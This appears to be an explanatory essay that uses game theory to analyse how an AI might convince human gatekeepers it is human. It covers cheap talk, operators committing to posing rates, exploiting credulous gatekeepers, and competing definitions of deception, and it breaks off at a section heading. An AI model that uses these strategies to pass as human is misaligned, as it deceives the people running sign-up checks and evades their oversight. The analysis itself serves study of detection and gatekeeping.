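# Deception in access games: when an AI must convince a human gatekeeper that it is human

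## The gatekeeper's decision and the rules of the game

In an access game, an applicant who may be a human or an AI asks a gatekeeper for entry. The term is descriptive and not an established one. The gatekeeper wants to admit only humans, but cannot see which is asking and has to decide from what the applicant writes or does. Relevant results come from the economics of signalling, security research, statistics and the long argument over the Turing test.

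Datasci.social is a small community on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers. In a post at the end of August, Szell (2026), one of its administrators, announced a new rule: "Only human users." AI bots had increased attempted sign-ups by more than 1000% within weeks. Szell added that the bots "won't care", and the rule by itself keeps nobody out. The administrators were already approving registrations by hand, which *One year old* (2023) explains as a way to prevent malicious accounts from swamping the server overnight. Each applicant must give a reason for joining. According to the server's moderation page, the volunteers who read these reasons consider AI-generated templates inadequate, as well as answers like "networking" or "coming from twitter", so a human who answers in a hurry can also fail the check.

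### The order of play

Game theorists call this kind of situation a signalling game. One player knows something and acts, and another player, who doesn't know it, responds to the act. An access game has four steps.

1. Chance draws the applicant's type, human or AI. The type is human with probability p. The applicant knows the result; the gatekeeper knows only p, which is the prior.
2. The applicant sends a signal. This can be a written reason, an answer to a test question, a way of typing, or nothing at all.
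3. The gatekeeper sees the signal and revises the prior into a posterior, q, the probability that this applicant is human given the signal.
4. The gatekeeper admits or refuses, and both players collect their payoffs.

The hypothetical draw in step 1 represents what the moderators at datasci.social know before they read an application, which is roughly the share of humans among the people and programs that apply.

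The payoffs need three positive numbers:

| Applicant's type | If admitted | If refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human | gatekeeper gains b, applicant gains v | both get 0 |
| AI | gatekeeper loses d, applicant gains v | both get 0 |

For a spam bot, v is what access is worth to whoever runs the bot. Giving both types the same v is a simplification, since an account is hardly worth the same to a spammer and a scientist, but it is useful because it gives both types an equal incentive to get in. Any difference between them must then come from which signals each type can produce and how much producing them reduces its payoff.

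The loss d is the harm done by an AI that the gatekeeper has let in as a human. Automation itself need not be harmful. For example, according to Shrivastava in *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human, bots*, Reddit plans to label permitted automated accounts "[App]" and may require accounts that look suspicious to confirm that a human is behind them.

The gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. In a false admission, the gatekeeper lets in an AI and loses d. In a false refusal, the gatekeeper turns away a human and forgoes b, which is a loss even though the table shows 0.

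### The admission threshold

Suppose the gatekeeper has read the application and arrived at the posterior q. Admitting brings b with probability q and costs d with probability 1 − q, so its average payoff is

qb − (1 − q)d.

Refusing brings 0. Admitting is therefore at least as good when qb ≥ (1 − q)d. Adding qd to both sides gives q(b + d) ≥ d, and so

q ≥ d/(b + d).

The right-hand side is the admission threshold. At exact equality the gatekeeper does equally well either way, and the convention here is to admit.

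The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to b. If b = 1 and d = 4 (numbers invented for illustration), one admitted AI cancels the benefit of four admitted humans, and the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A gatekeeper who is 75% sure that the applicant is human should still refuse. If an admitted AI did only as much harm as an admitted human did good, the threshold would be 0.5. It approaches 1 as the harm grows, and the harm can be serious. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* reports that the relaunched community site went offline over what its chief executive called "an unprecedented bot problem".

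### From signal to posterior

The posterior comes from Bayes' rule. In another example with invented numbers, 50 humans and 50 AIs apply, and 40 of the humans and 10 of the AIs write a specific reason for joining. Humans wrote 40 of these 50 applications, so the probability that any one of them came from a human is q = 40/50 = 0.8.

In general, let h be the probability that a human sends the signal and a the probability that an AI does. Then

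q = ph / (ph + (1 − p)a).

The rule is simpler in odds, that is, the probability of "human" divided by the probability of "AI":

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × (h/a).

The last factor, h/a, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the signal points towards a human. In the head count it is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information, and a ratio below 1 points towards an AI.

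The threshold has an odds form as well: q ≥ d/(b + d) is the same condition as q/(1 − q) ≥ d/b. Putting the two together gives the rule that the gatekeeper applies to the evidence. Admit when

h/a ≥ (d/b) × (1 − p)/p.

The left side concerns this applicant's signal. The right side is fixed before the applicant has written a word. With b = 1 and d = 4 it takes these values:

| Prior p | Likelihood ratio needed | Applicant who offers no evidence |
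|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | refused |
| 0.5 | 4 | refused |
| 0.8 | 1 | admitted, just |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | admitted |

At p = 0.5, the applicant needs a signal that a human is four times as likely to send as an AI is. The specific reason in the head count meets this requirement exactly, so a gatekeeper who admits everyone who gives it breaks even, gaining 40 from the 40 humans and losing 40 from the ten AIs.

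At p = 0.9, by contrast, silence gets the applicant in, provided that humans and AIs are equally likely to be silent, since its ratio of 1 is well above 0.44. Even a signal that an AI is twice as likely to send as a human (a ratio of 0.5) is not enough for a refusal. This leniency is reasonable because admitting everybody at this prior earns an average of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per applicant, although one in ten is an AI. An AI that applies here does not need to deceive anyone through its answers, because the high share of humans among applicants is enough to get it admitted even if it stays silent.

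Some large sites act much as this rule suggests. Reddit will check only accounts that show signs of automation, such as unusually rapid posting, according to Jacobs in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*. X also requires flagged accounts to take a test, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). In the game's terms, an ordinary account starts above the threshold and stays there until its behaviour lowers the posterior. These sites then ask for more evidence before deciding, an option the basic game leaves out.

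The rule also explains why a surge of bots makes it harder for humans to get in. Suppose a server used to receive nine human applications for every AI one, and AI applications then increase elevenfold while human applications hold steady. The prior drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and the ratio needed rises from 0.44 to about 4.9. The same person who would have got in with a blank form before the surge now has to produce real evidence.

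### Why the signals need an equilibrium

So far h and a have been treated as fixed, but they depend on what applicants choose to send. In the head count, 40 of the 50 AIs wrote something generic. If a specific reason gets applicants in and takes no extra effort to write, those 40 would do better to write one too, and the ratio of 4 would no longer hold. The gatekeeper therefore has to consider who would want to send a signal to work out what it means, while applicants have to predict that interpretation when choosing what to send.

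Game theory deals with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that holds together from both sides. A strategy, in this setting, is a complete plan. The applicant's strategy lays down what a human would send and what an AI would send, possibly with some randomness. The gatekeeper's lays down a response to every possible signal, including signals that nobody is expected to send. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of such strategies together with the gatekeeper's beliefs, and it has to meet two conditions:

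- Nobody gains by deviating. Each type of applicant sends a signal that serves it best given how the gatekeeper responds, and the gatekeeper's response to each signal is best given the posterior.
- The posterior follows from the prior and the applicants' strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

To find an equilibrium, we usually guess which signal each type sends, compute the posteriors, and compare them with the threshold to get the gatekeeper's response. The guess fails if either type would then rather send a different signal. Some games have several equilibria. An equilibrium is called pooling if humans and AIs send the same signal and separating if they send different signals.

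Bayes' rule does not apply to a kind of form that no applicant submits. Suppose that in some equilibrium every applicant, human or AI, writes a reason. For a blank form, h and a are then both zero, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, and the definition allows the gatekeeper any belief about who sent it. Let p = 0.5 and d = 4, so that the gatekeeper refuses everybody who writes a reason. The equilibrium holds if the gatekeeper believes that blank forms come from AIs, because the gatekeeper then refuses those too and no applicant gains by switching. If the gatekeeper believes that they come from humans, blank forms get in, so every applicant switches to them and the equilibrium fails. An equilibrium can therefore depend on a belief that no applicant ever tests. Game theorists often reject equilibria whose untested beliefs look unreasonable, but that requires a further argument about which beliefs are reasonable.

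### Turing's games

The best-known game in which a machine tries to pass for human before a human judge comes from Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with a party game for three. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, puts typewritten questions to both, and must finally say which is which. A tries to make C answer wrongly, and B tries to help C. Turing then replaced A with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, therefore treat the man's success at passing for a woman as the benchmark for the machine. They also point out that Turing set no time limit. Many later experiments took their five-minute limit from his forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator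 would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

The two-player version dates from a BBC radio discussion, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the single interrogator and faces one contestant at a time. It judges repeatedly, sometimes facing a real man, and the machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts from the broadcast that the jury may ask anything and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks". Turing had already suggested one such trick in 1950, when he wrote that a machine good at sums should make deliberate mistakes.

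The two-player game is close to an access game in its moves. The three-player game is less similar, because the interrogator, C, knows that exactly one of the two contestants is the machine. C only has to compare them and, if the two sets of answers are independent, should name as human the one whose answers have the higher human-to-machine likelihood ratio. A gatekeeper has no such guarantee and may have to admit both or refuse both. B also tries to help C, whereas a human at a gate wants to get in and will write whatever seems human to the gatekeeper.

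The main difference, though, is the scoring. Turing's judge has to be right, and mistaking a machine for a human counts the same as the reverse. That is the case b = d, with a threshold of 0.5. A gatekeeper is also responsible for what happens after the door opens. If humans and machines are equally common and a contestant's answers have a likelihood ratio of 2, the posterior is 0.67, so the judge declares the contestant human but a gatekeeper with d = 4 refuses entry. If instead p = 0.9 at the gate and the ratio is 0.5, the gatekeeper opens the door, while a judge who sees as many machines as humans says "machine". Whether a machine would get past a given gate therefore depends on d/b and p as well as on its score in a Turing test. If a judge is right 70 per cent of the time about both humans and AIs, a verdict of "human" has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which is too weak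 for the gatekeeper who needs 4.

In the "AI box" thought experiment, an AI tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. This is a different problem because the gatekeeper already knows that they are talking to an AI.

Turing declined to go into "the theory of the game" and assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. That assumption does not always hold in an access game, because the AI gains nothing from resembling a human more closely than the gatekeeper's threshold requires. If the gatekeeper's prior belief that the AI is human is high enough, the AI does not need to resemble a human at all.

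## When claiming to be human costs nothing

The easiest signal to send a gatekeeper is the sentence "I am human." Anyone can type it without effort, and the gatekeeper can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. A written reason for joining, like the one datasci.social asks for, is also cheap talk if a language model can produce a good one in seconds.

As long as humans and AIs both want to get in, and either can claim to be human without effort or penalty, the gatekeeper can't learn anything useful from the claim, however much they discount it. The proof is only a few lines long.

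### The proof

Each applicant chooses a message from a list, and every message is free to send. The list can contain any messages, such as "I am human", "I am an AI", a blank form or three pages about the applicant's childhood. For each message, the gatekeeper admits the sender with some probability from 0 to 1.

1. Let x be the highest admission probability that any message earns. In equilibrium nobody sends a message that earns less than x, because switching to a better one is free and both types want to get in. Every message in use therefore earns x.
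2. Humans and AIs then get in equally often, and the gatekeeper's average payoff per applicant is x[pb − (1 − p)d]. The expression in brackets is the payoff from admitting everybody without reading a word.
3. The gatekeeper could instead ignore all messages and either admit everybody, for pb − (1 − p)d, or refuse everybody, for 0. An equilibrium response has to do at least as well as the better of these two. Since x lies between 0 and 1, it cannot do better either. The payoff is therefore exactly what the gatekeeper would get from the prior alone.

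If the prior is above the admission threshold, the bracket is positive and only x = 1 satisfies step 3. If the prior is below the threshold, only x = 0 does. If the two are equal, the bracket is zero and x can take any value, so the gatekeeper may admit some applicants and refuse others, but the average payoff is still 0.

This holds even if humans and AIs don't value entry equally, as long as both value it. Announcing in advance which claims will get people in doesn't help the gatekeeper, because both humans and AIs would then make those claims. The argument depends on every message being as easy for an AI as for a human, so Step 1 can fail if a message is a task that is harder for an AI.

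### Pooling at a closed gate

The proof rules out any separating equilibrium. Suppose humans wrote "I am human" and AIs wrote "I am an AI". The gatekeeper would know every applicant's type and admit only the first group, so each AI would do better by writing "I am human" too. A pooling equilibrium always exists. Everybody sends the same message, and the gatekeeper ignores it, as they would any other message. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that every cheap-talk game has such an outcome, which economists call a babbling equilibrium.

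There are also equilibria in between, in which free claims carry some information, but this can happen only when the information makes no difference to who gets in. Take b = 1 and d = 4 again, so that the threshold is 0.8, and let 100 humans and 100 AIs apply. All the humans and 50 of the AIs write "I am human", while the other 50 AIs admit to being AIs. Of the 150 applicants who claim to be human, 100 are, which gives a posterior of 0.67. The gatekeeper refuses them, and also refuses the 50 who admit to being AIs. No applicant gains by changing their message, since nobody gets in whatever they write. The posterior has moved from 0.5 to 0.67 for one group and to 0 for the other, but the decision is the same as it was at the prior.

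The following table shows the outcome at several priors, with b and d unchanged. The last column gives the average payoff of a gatekeeper who could see each applicant's type.

| Prior p | Who gets in | Gatekeeper's payoff with free claims | Payoff if types were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | nobody | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | nobody | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | anything from nobody to everybody | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | everybody | 0.5 | 0.9 |

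If p = 0.5 and an AI imitates humans perfectly, its application reads exactly like a human's, and an interrogator in Turing's game could do no better than guess. The gatekeeper still refuses it, along with every human. Perfect imitation doesn't help the AI, and it takes away the humans' only way to stand out. The person in the earlier example, whose blank form stopped being enough after a surge of bots, is in the same position and now needs evidence that an AI couldn't write effortlessly.

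The gatekeeper loses most from being unable to tell humans from AIs when the prior probability that an applicant is human is right at the threshold of 0.8. Refusing everybody then forgoes a benefit of 0.8 per applicant, and admitting everybody causes the same amount of harm. The loss is smaller at 0.9, because there are few AIs to admit by mistake, and at 0.2, because there are few humans to turn away.

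### When interests partly agree

Cheap talk is sometimes useful. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender privately sees a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The receiver hears a free message from the sender and tries to pick an action as close to the number as possible. The sender wants the action to be slightly higher than the number, say by 1/20.

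Exact reports cannot work, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add 1/20 to each. Rougher reports can work if, for example, the sender can say only "below 0.4" or "above 0.4". The receiver then responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.2 or 0.7. A sender who has seen exactly 0.4 wants the action to be 0.45, which is halfway between the two responses, so either message is equally good. A sender with a lower number prefers 0.2 and one with a higher number prefers 0.7, so both report truthfully. With this amount of bias, the sender can communicate at most three ranges. That maximum falls as the bias grows, until only babbling is possible.

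This works because senders who have seen different numbers want different actions, whereas a human and a spam bot at the gate both want to be admitted. To make free claims informative, the gatekeeper would have to offer something that some AIs prefer to admission as a human. Reddit's planned "[App]" label for permitted automated accounts might do this. In an invented example, 80 of the 100 AIs are useful tools whose operators would rather have a labelled account than pass for human, so they declare themselves truthfully. The other 20 are spam bots. That leaves 120 applicants who claim to be human, of whom 100 are, so the posterior probability that a claimant is human is 0.83, just high enough for the gatekeeper to admit them. The gatekeeper gains 100 from the humans and loses 80 to the spam bots, which is better than refusing everybody, even before counting any benefit from the labelled tools.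 The spam bots are admitted too, so they benefit from the other AIs' honesty.

In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) similarly find that, in a model where communication evolves, the degree of common interest strongly predicts how much information passes between sender and receiver. They also report rare cases in which substantial information passes with almost no common interest. No such exception can help the gatekeeper in an equilibrium of the basic access game, because the proof requires only that both types want to get in.

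### When the sender can commit to a rule

In the access game, an applicant knows its type before deciding what to say. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender instead commits to a rule for generating messages before learning the facts, and shows the rule to the receiver. The paper's leading example is a prosecutor who can choose how to investigate but must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, even though the judge knows how it was designed.

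The same can happen at the gate. Suppose that a single operator runs all 100 AIs and can bind itself publicly to a rule under which each AI poses as human with a certain probability, r, and otherwise admits to being an AI. The humans all say that they are human. A claim to be human then has a likelihood ratio of 1/r, and the posterior is

q = p / (p + (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.5 and r = 1/4, the posterior probability that a claimant is human is 0.5/0.625, or exactly 0.8. In the head count, all 100 humans and 25 of the 100 AIs claim to be human. The gatekeeper admits these 125 and keeps out the other 75 AIs. It gains 100 from the humans and loses 100 from the AIs, so it does no better than if it refused everyone. The operator gets 25 AIs in, whereas none would get in if they all claimed to be human. The humans gain even more from the rule, since all 100 of them get in instead of none.

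The highest posing rate that keeps the gate open is r = (b/d) × p/(1 − p), capped at 1. This rate is only 1/16 when p is 0.2, and all the AIs can pose when p is 0.8 or higher.

This arrangement fails without the power to commit to it. Each of the 75 AIs that confess could get in by claiming to be human, so each would switch. Even one extra poser would leave 100 humans among 126 applicants, slightly less than 80 per cent, and a gatekeeper who knew of the change would refuse the whole group. The temptation is stronger with many separate operators, because each gains the full benefit of its own extra poser, while a refusal harms all of them and the humans.

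### Whether pooling is deception

At p = 0.9 every applicant says "I am human", the gatekeeper assigns each a 90 per cent probability of being human, and 90 per cent of them are. An AI that gets in this way has lied, but the gatekeeper's probabilities are correct, so it is unclear whether the AI has deceived anybody.

Definitions of deception differ on this, so it helps to test them on three versions of the gate. In each version, an AI says "I am human", gets in, and leaves the gatekeeper 4 worse off.

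- **The indifferent gate.** The prior is 0.9 and everybody claims to be human. The gatekeeper would admit an applicant who wrote anything else, too.
- **The attentive gate.** The prior is again 0.9 and everybody claims to be human, but the gatekeeper would refuse an applicant who wrote "I am an AI".
- **The quarter-rule gate.** The prior is 0.5, and the AIs are bound to pose as human a quarter of the time.

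Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief. In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms wanted a definition that would also cover insects and bacteria. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, sets out his proposal in detail. In his view, a signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Misinformation is deception if senders send it systematically and benefit from it at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each side would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

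This makes the AI a deceiver at the quarter-rule gate. Its claim lowers the probability of "AI" from 0.5 to 0.2, the AI gets in where a gatekeeper who knew the truth would have refused, and the gatekeeper loses 4. The AI still deceives even though the gatekeeper knows the rule and breaks even on average. At the other two gates the claim doesn't change any probabilities, because everybody makes it. Fallis and Lewis call a signal that senders use in every state "simply uninformative", so the claim cannot be deceptive on this account.

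Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea that deception is misleading the receiver to the sender's benefit, but they think Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn one over and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The ball is under only one of them, so the probability of a false possibility has risen. By Skyrms's test, that makes the empty cup misleading, even though it only ruled out a place where the ball is not. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate.

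With just two possibilities, human and AI, this correction changes nothing, because any probability one loses the other gains. It matters when the gatekeeper considers a third possibility. Suppose a moderator who has not yet opened the queue thinks it 90 per cent likely that nobody has applied, 9 per cent likely that a human has, and 1 per cent likely that an AI has (invented numbers). The moderator then finds an application saying "I am human", which an AI sent. The probabilities are now 90 per cent human and 10 per cent AI. On Skyrms's test the application is misinformation, since "human" is false and has gone from 9 to 90 per cent. On the corrected test it isn't, because the truth has also become ten times as probable and the moderator has dropped only the mistaken idea that the queue was empty. The result of Skyrms's test therefore depends on whether the starting probabilities are taken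 before or after the moderator learns of the application.

This resembles a well-known case from biology. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the trick was new, the signal made a male far too confident that he had found a mate. Once the males' responses have adjusted, the signal indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, in the usual proportions. Skyrms calls this deception. Fallis and Lewis concede that it seems deceptive but conclude that it isn't at equilibrium. They regard it as sneaky, and classify such cases as what other philosophers call keeping somebody in the dark.

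Many readers will find it hard to accept that a false signal stops being deceptive once everyone allows for it. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* examines this question using work by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who take a signal's meaning from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have a common interest. In an access game, that is the case where the applicant is human, since human applicants and the gatekeeper both want humans to be recognised. "I am human" therefore means that the applicant is human even when an AI says it, and the AI exploits a meaning it did nothing to establish.

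A reader's comment on the essay objects that listeners often make no allowance for lies. Suppose that 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. If you ask a stranger "Are you good?" and hear "yes", the probability that they are good rises from 49 to 96 per cent, so an evil liar who gives that answer succeeds completely. Another commenter replies that evil people who think strategically would all lie, so the 49 per cent who confess need some explanation. The cheap-talk proof supports this reply when everyone wants the same response from the listener. The first commenter is still right about any population in which some senders dislike lying or, like the AIs at the quarter-rule gate, cannot lie as often as they want.

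Another comment casts doubt on accuracy as the test. A seeker knows that an object is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west, and that two thirds of witnesses want to help and one third want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and walks in the worst possible direction. Yet the probability given to the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so if that is what accuracy means, the witness has not misled the seeker. By the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors over all four directions, the witness has misled the seeker, because the total error rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis deliberately leave open the choice between such measures. The measures agree at a gate with two types, so the choice matters only when the gatekeeper is weighing more than two possibilities.

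Fallis and Lewis also require that the benefit to the sender explain why the sender keeps sending the misleading signal. In one of their games, a sender earns 4 by misleading the receiver, more than it would earn by telling the truth, but a different signal that misleads nobody would earn 12. They argue that the misleading signal may then be an accident. An AI might likewise write "I am human" only because it learned to write from human text. But if the claim gets it past the gatekeeper and its operator keeps using the AI for that reason, the benefit explains the behaviour, as Fallis and Lewis require, even though nobody intended to deceive.

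Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes a different test in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (2012). As Fallis and Lewis describe it, he counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signal by becoming more common. By this test, posing is deceptive at the quarter-rule gate, where any more of it would make the gatekeeper stop admitting people who claim to be human, but not at p = 0.9, where all the AIs already pose and the gate stays open. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), Martínez objects to linking deception with undermining. He presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes while information still gets through, unlike at p = 0.9, where the claims carry no information. Fallis and Lewis agree with the objection but not with his way of testing it. They argue that one of his counterexamples does contain an undermining use, because the receiver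 abandons the old response to a signal once it becomes common enough. Martínez also criticises Skyrms in *Deception as Cooperation*, arguing that his account labels some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

Sobel distinguishes lying, deception and damage, which ordinary speech often conflates. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. It is damaging if it leaves the receiver with a lower payoff than another message would have. An AI that says "I am human" is lying at all three gates, whether or not the gatekeeper believes it. Whether the message is deceptive depends on what the gatekeeper would have believed if the AI had written "I am an AI".

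At the indifferent gate, a confession would have changed nothing. Sobel finds no deception when the receiver's beliefs are the same after every message, and there is no damage either, because the gatekeeper would have admitted the AI anyway. At the attentive gate, a confession would have raised the probability of "AI" from 0.1 to 1 and kept the AI out, so the claim to be human is both deceptive and damaging. The two gates look identical from outside, because everybody writes the same thing and gets in. They differ only in how the gatekeeper would treat a confession, which nobody makes.

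It is uncomfortable for a definition to depend on this, because a perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives the gatekeeper so much freedom in interpreting unsent messages. Sobel considers using the prior as the benchmark instead and gives two reasons against it. A message could then count as deceptive without having influenced anybody, and outside equilibrium the sender might sometimes be unable to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving. The AI at the attentive gate can do so by confessing that it is an AI, but it will then be refused entry.

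An AI can also deceive the gatekeeper without causing damage. In the earlier example at p = 0.5, half the AIs confess and the other half claim to be human, which moves the gatekeeper's beliefs away from the truth. This is deception in Sobel's sense, but the gatekeeper refuses these AIs either way and loses nothing.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) brings intention and false belief back into the definition of deception. It uses causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs influence one another. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief and intention are both defined through behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition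 to be true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane and colleagues' first example is close to the attentive gate. A signaller, which is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, can defend or retreat. Its opponent wants to attack only weak signallers. In equilibrium, both types defend, and the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. The researchers count a weak signaller that defends as deceptive because the opponent acts exactly as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, even though the opponent is correct to believe that the signaller is strong with probability 0.9. A simple learning agent trained without safeguards arrived at this deceptive policy. The examples are tiny, as the researchers acknowledge, and one could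 find the best policy without training.

By this definition the AI deceives the gatekeeper at the attentive gate and the quarter-rule gate. It doesn't at the indifferent gate, where it would have been let in even if it had confessed, so getting in gives it no reason to prefer the lie. The definition's weak point is its notion of belief. A gatekeeper with d = 4 who is 75 per cent sure that an applicant is human will refuse, just as if the applicant were known to be an AI, so the definition counts the gatekeeper as believing that it is an AI. If d were 1, the same gatekeeper with the same evidence would count as believing that the applicant is human. The definition does have the advantage of not requiring access to anyone's mind, which is helpful when one of the players is a machine.

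All five definitions count the AI's claim as deception at the quarter-rule gate, and none does at the indifferent gate once the application has arrived. They disagree only about the attentive gate. Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and Godfrey-Smith find no deception there because the claim leaves the gatekeeper no worse informed than before and cannot become any more common. Sobel and the causal-game definition do find deception, because the AI could have told the truth and would have been kept out if it had. Comparing the claim with the truth, as these last two do, seems more useful to somebody running a gate, because it identifies the cases in which getting AIs to disclose what they are would change a decision.

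### Gatekeepers who misjudge the applicants

So far, the gatekeeper has known how often AIs pose as human. If the gatekeeper misjudges this rate, their beliefs can be wrong on average as well as about a single applicant.

The extreme case is what Sobel calls a credulous receiver, who takes every message at its accepted meaning. On reading "I am human", a credulous gatekeeper becomes certain that the applicant is human, even if an AI wrote it. If p = 0.5 and every AI poses as human, the gatekeeper admits everybody and loses 1.5 per applicant on average, whereas refusing everybody would lose nothing. It is hard to say whether this behaviour is unreasonable. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines judge deception from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably, but Sobel points out that "reasonable" might mean credulous, fully rational or a mixture of the two.

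Less extreme errors can do equal harm. Suppose the gatekeeper believes that only a quarter of AIs pose as human, when all of them do. The gatekeeper calculates a posterior probability of 0.8 that someone claiming to be human is human, and so opens the gate, but only half of those admitted are human. In effect, the gatekeeper trusts three quarters of the AIs not to pose as human, though nothing prevents them from doing so. At this prior, any estimate of the posing rate up to a quarter leads to the same loss of 1.5.

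Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, studies what happens when some players are fully rational and others follow simple habits, such as always telling the truth or always believing what they hear. His players have opposed interests and send free messages about what they intend to do. In some of his equilibria, the rational players exploit the simpler ones without being fooled themselves. In the access game, a few credulous gatekeepers are likewise enough to change how AIs behave toward all gatekeepers. Half of the AIs in the earlier example confessed only because lying gained them nothing. If even one gatekeeper in a hundred is credulous, and an AI can't tell which, lying gives it a one per cent chance of entry without penalty. Every AI then claims to be human, even to gatekeepers who don't believe it.

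A gatekeeper can also go wrong while relying on accurate statistics. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010), players group different situations together and know only how others behave on average within each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs tell the truth about what they are in 90 per cent of all conversations, most of which are with people who have asked an assistant for help. At the gate, where lying benefits them, they always lie. A gatekeeper who applies the general figure expects one AI in ten to pose as human. Starting from a prior of 0.5, the gatekeeper reaches a posterior of 0.91 that a claimant is human and admits everyone who makes the claim, though only half of them are human. Gregory McWhirter's definition of deception, which Fallis and Lewis discuss and reject, also assumes a receiver who knows only what the average sender does. A rogue sender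 deceives this receiver by departing from the average to its own advantage.

The gatekeeper could correct this estimate from experience, but only after finding out which admitted accounts were AIs. Spam bots are soon discovered, but if an AI keeps behaving like a human member, the gatekeeper doesn't revise the estimate and admits the next AI by the same mistake.

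## Tasks and tests meant to be harder for an AI

A gatekeeper who learns nothing from applicants' claims can still set them a task that is harder for an AI than for a human. Economists have studied this approach since Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can't see how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 1/2, and it makes nobody better at the job. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everybody else. Reaching y raises a worker's pay by 1, but costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. If y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by reaching it, so the requirement sorts the workers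 perfectly.

### The separation condition

At the gate, let a task cost a human e and an AI f, and suppose the gatekeeper admits everyone who completes it and refuses everyone else. A human who completes the task ends up with v − e, so humans do it if e is at most v. An AI would end up with v − f, so AIs stay away if f is at least v. A separating equilibrium therefore exists when

e ≤ v ≤ f.

Suppose access is worth $2 to every applicant, and the task takes 50 cents' worth of a human's time but $3 of an AI operator's computing (all money values here are invented). Humans complete it and come out $1.50 ahead. An AI would lose $1, so it doesn't try. With p = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 4, the gatekeeper now earns 0.5 per applicant, as much as if it could see each applicant's type, whereas it earned nothing when claims were free. The task uses up the humans' time, but one two-thirds as long would take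 only 33 cents' worth from each human and would still deter the AIs, at a cost of $2.

A task that costs everybody the same can also separate humans from AIs, provided that access is worth more to humans. If an account is worth $2 to a person and 10 cents to a spammer, a 50-cent fee keeps the spammer out. This doesn't work against an AI whose operator values the account as highly as a person does.

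If the AI's cost falls from $3 to $1, the separating equilibrium no longer exists. If completing the task guaranteed entry, every AI would complete it and gain $1. The gatekeeper would then face 100 humans and 100 AIs who had all done the task, and would refuse them all.

A mixed equilibrium can survive. All 100 humans and 25 of the AIs complete the task, so someone who completes it has a 0.8 probability of being human. The gatekeeper is then indifferent between admitting and refusing them, and admits half at random. An AI that tries pays $1 for a 50% chance of access worth $2, so it is indifferent between trying and staying away. A human pays 50 cents for the same chance and comes out ahead on average. The gatekeeper gains 50 from admitting humans and loses 50 from admitting AIs, which is no better than admitting no one.

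If p is 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which everybody completes the task and gets in. The gatekeeper earns 0.5 per applicant, the same as when claims are free, and each human spends 50 cents on a task that doesn't show they are human. The equilibrium holds only because the gatekeeper believes that anyone who skipped the task would be an AI.

### Why a harder task can make things worse

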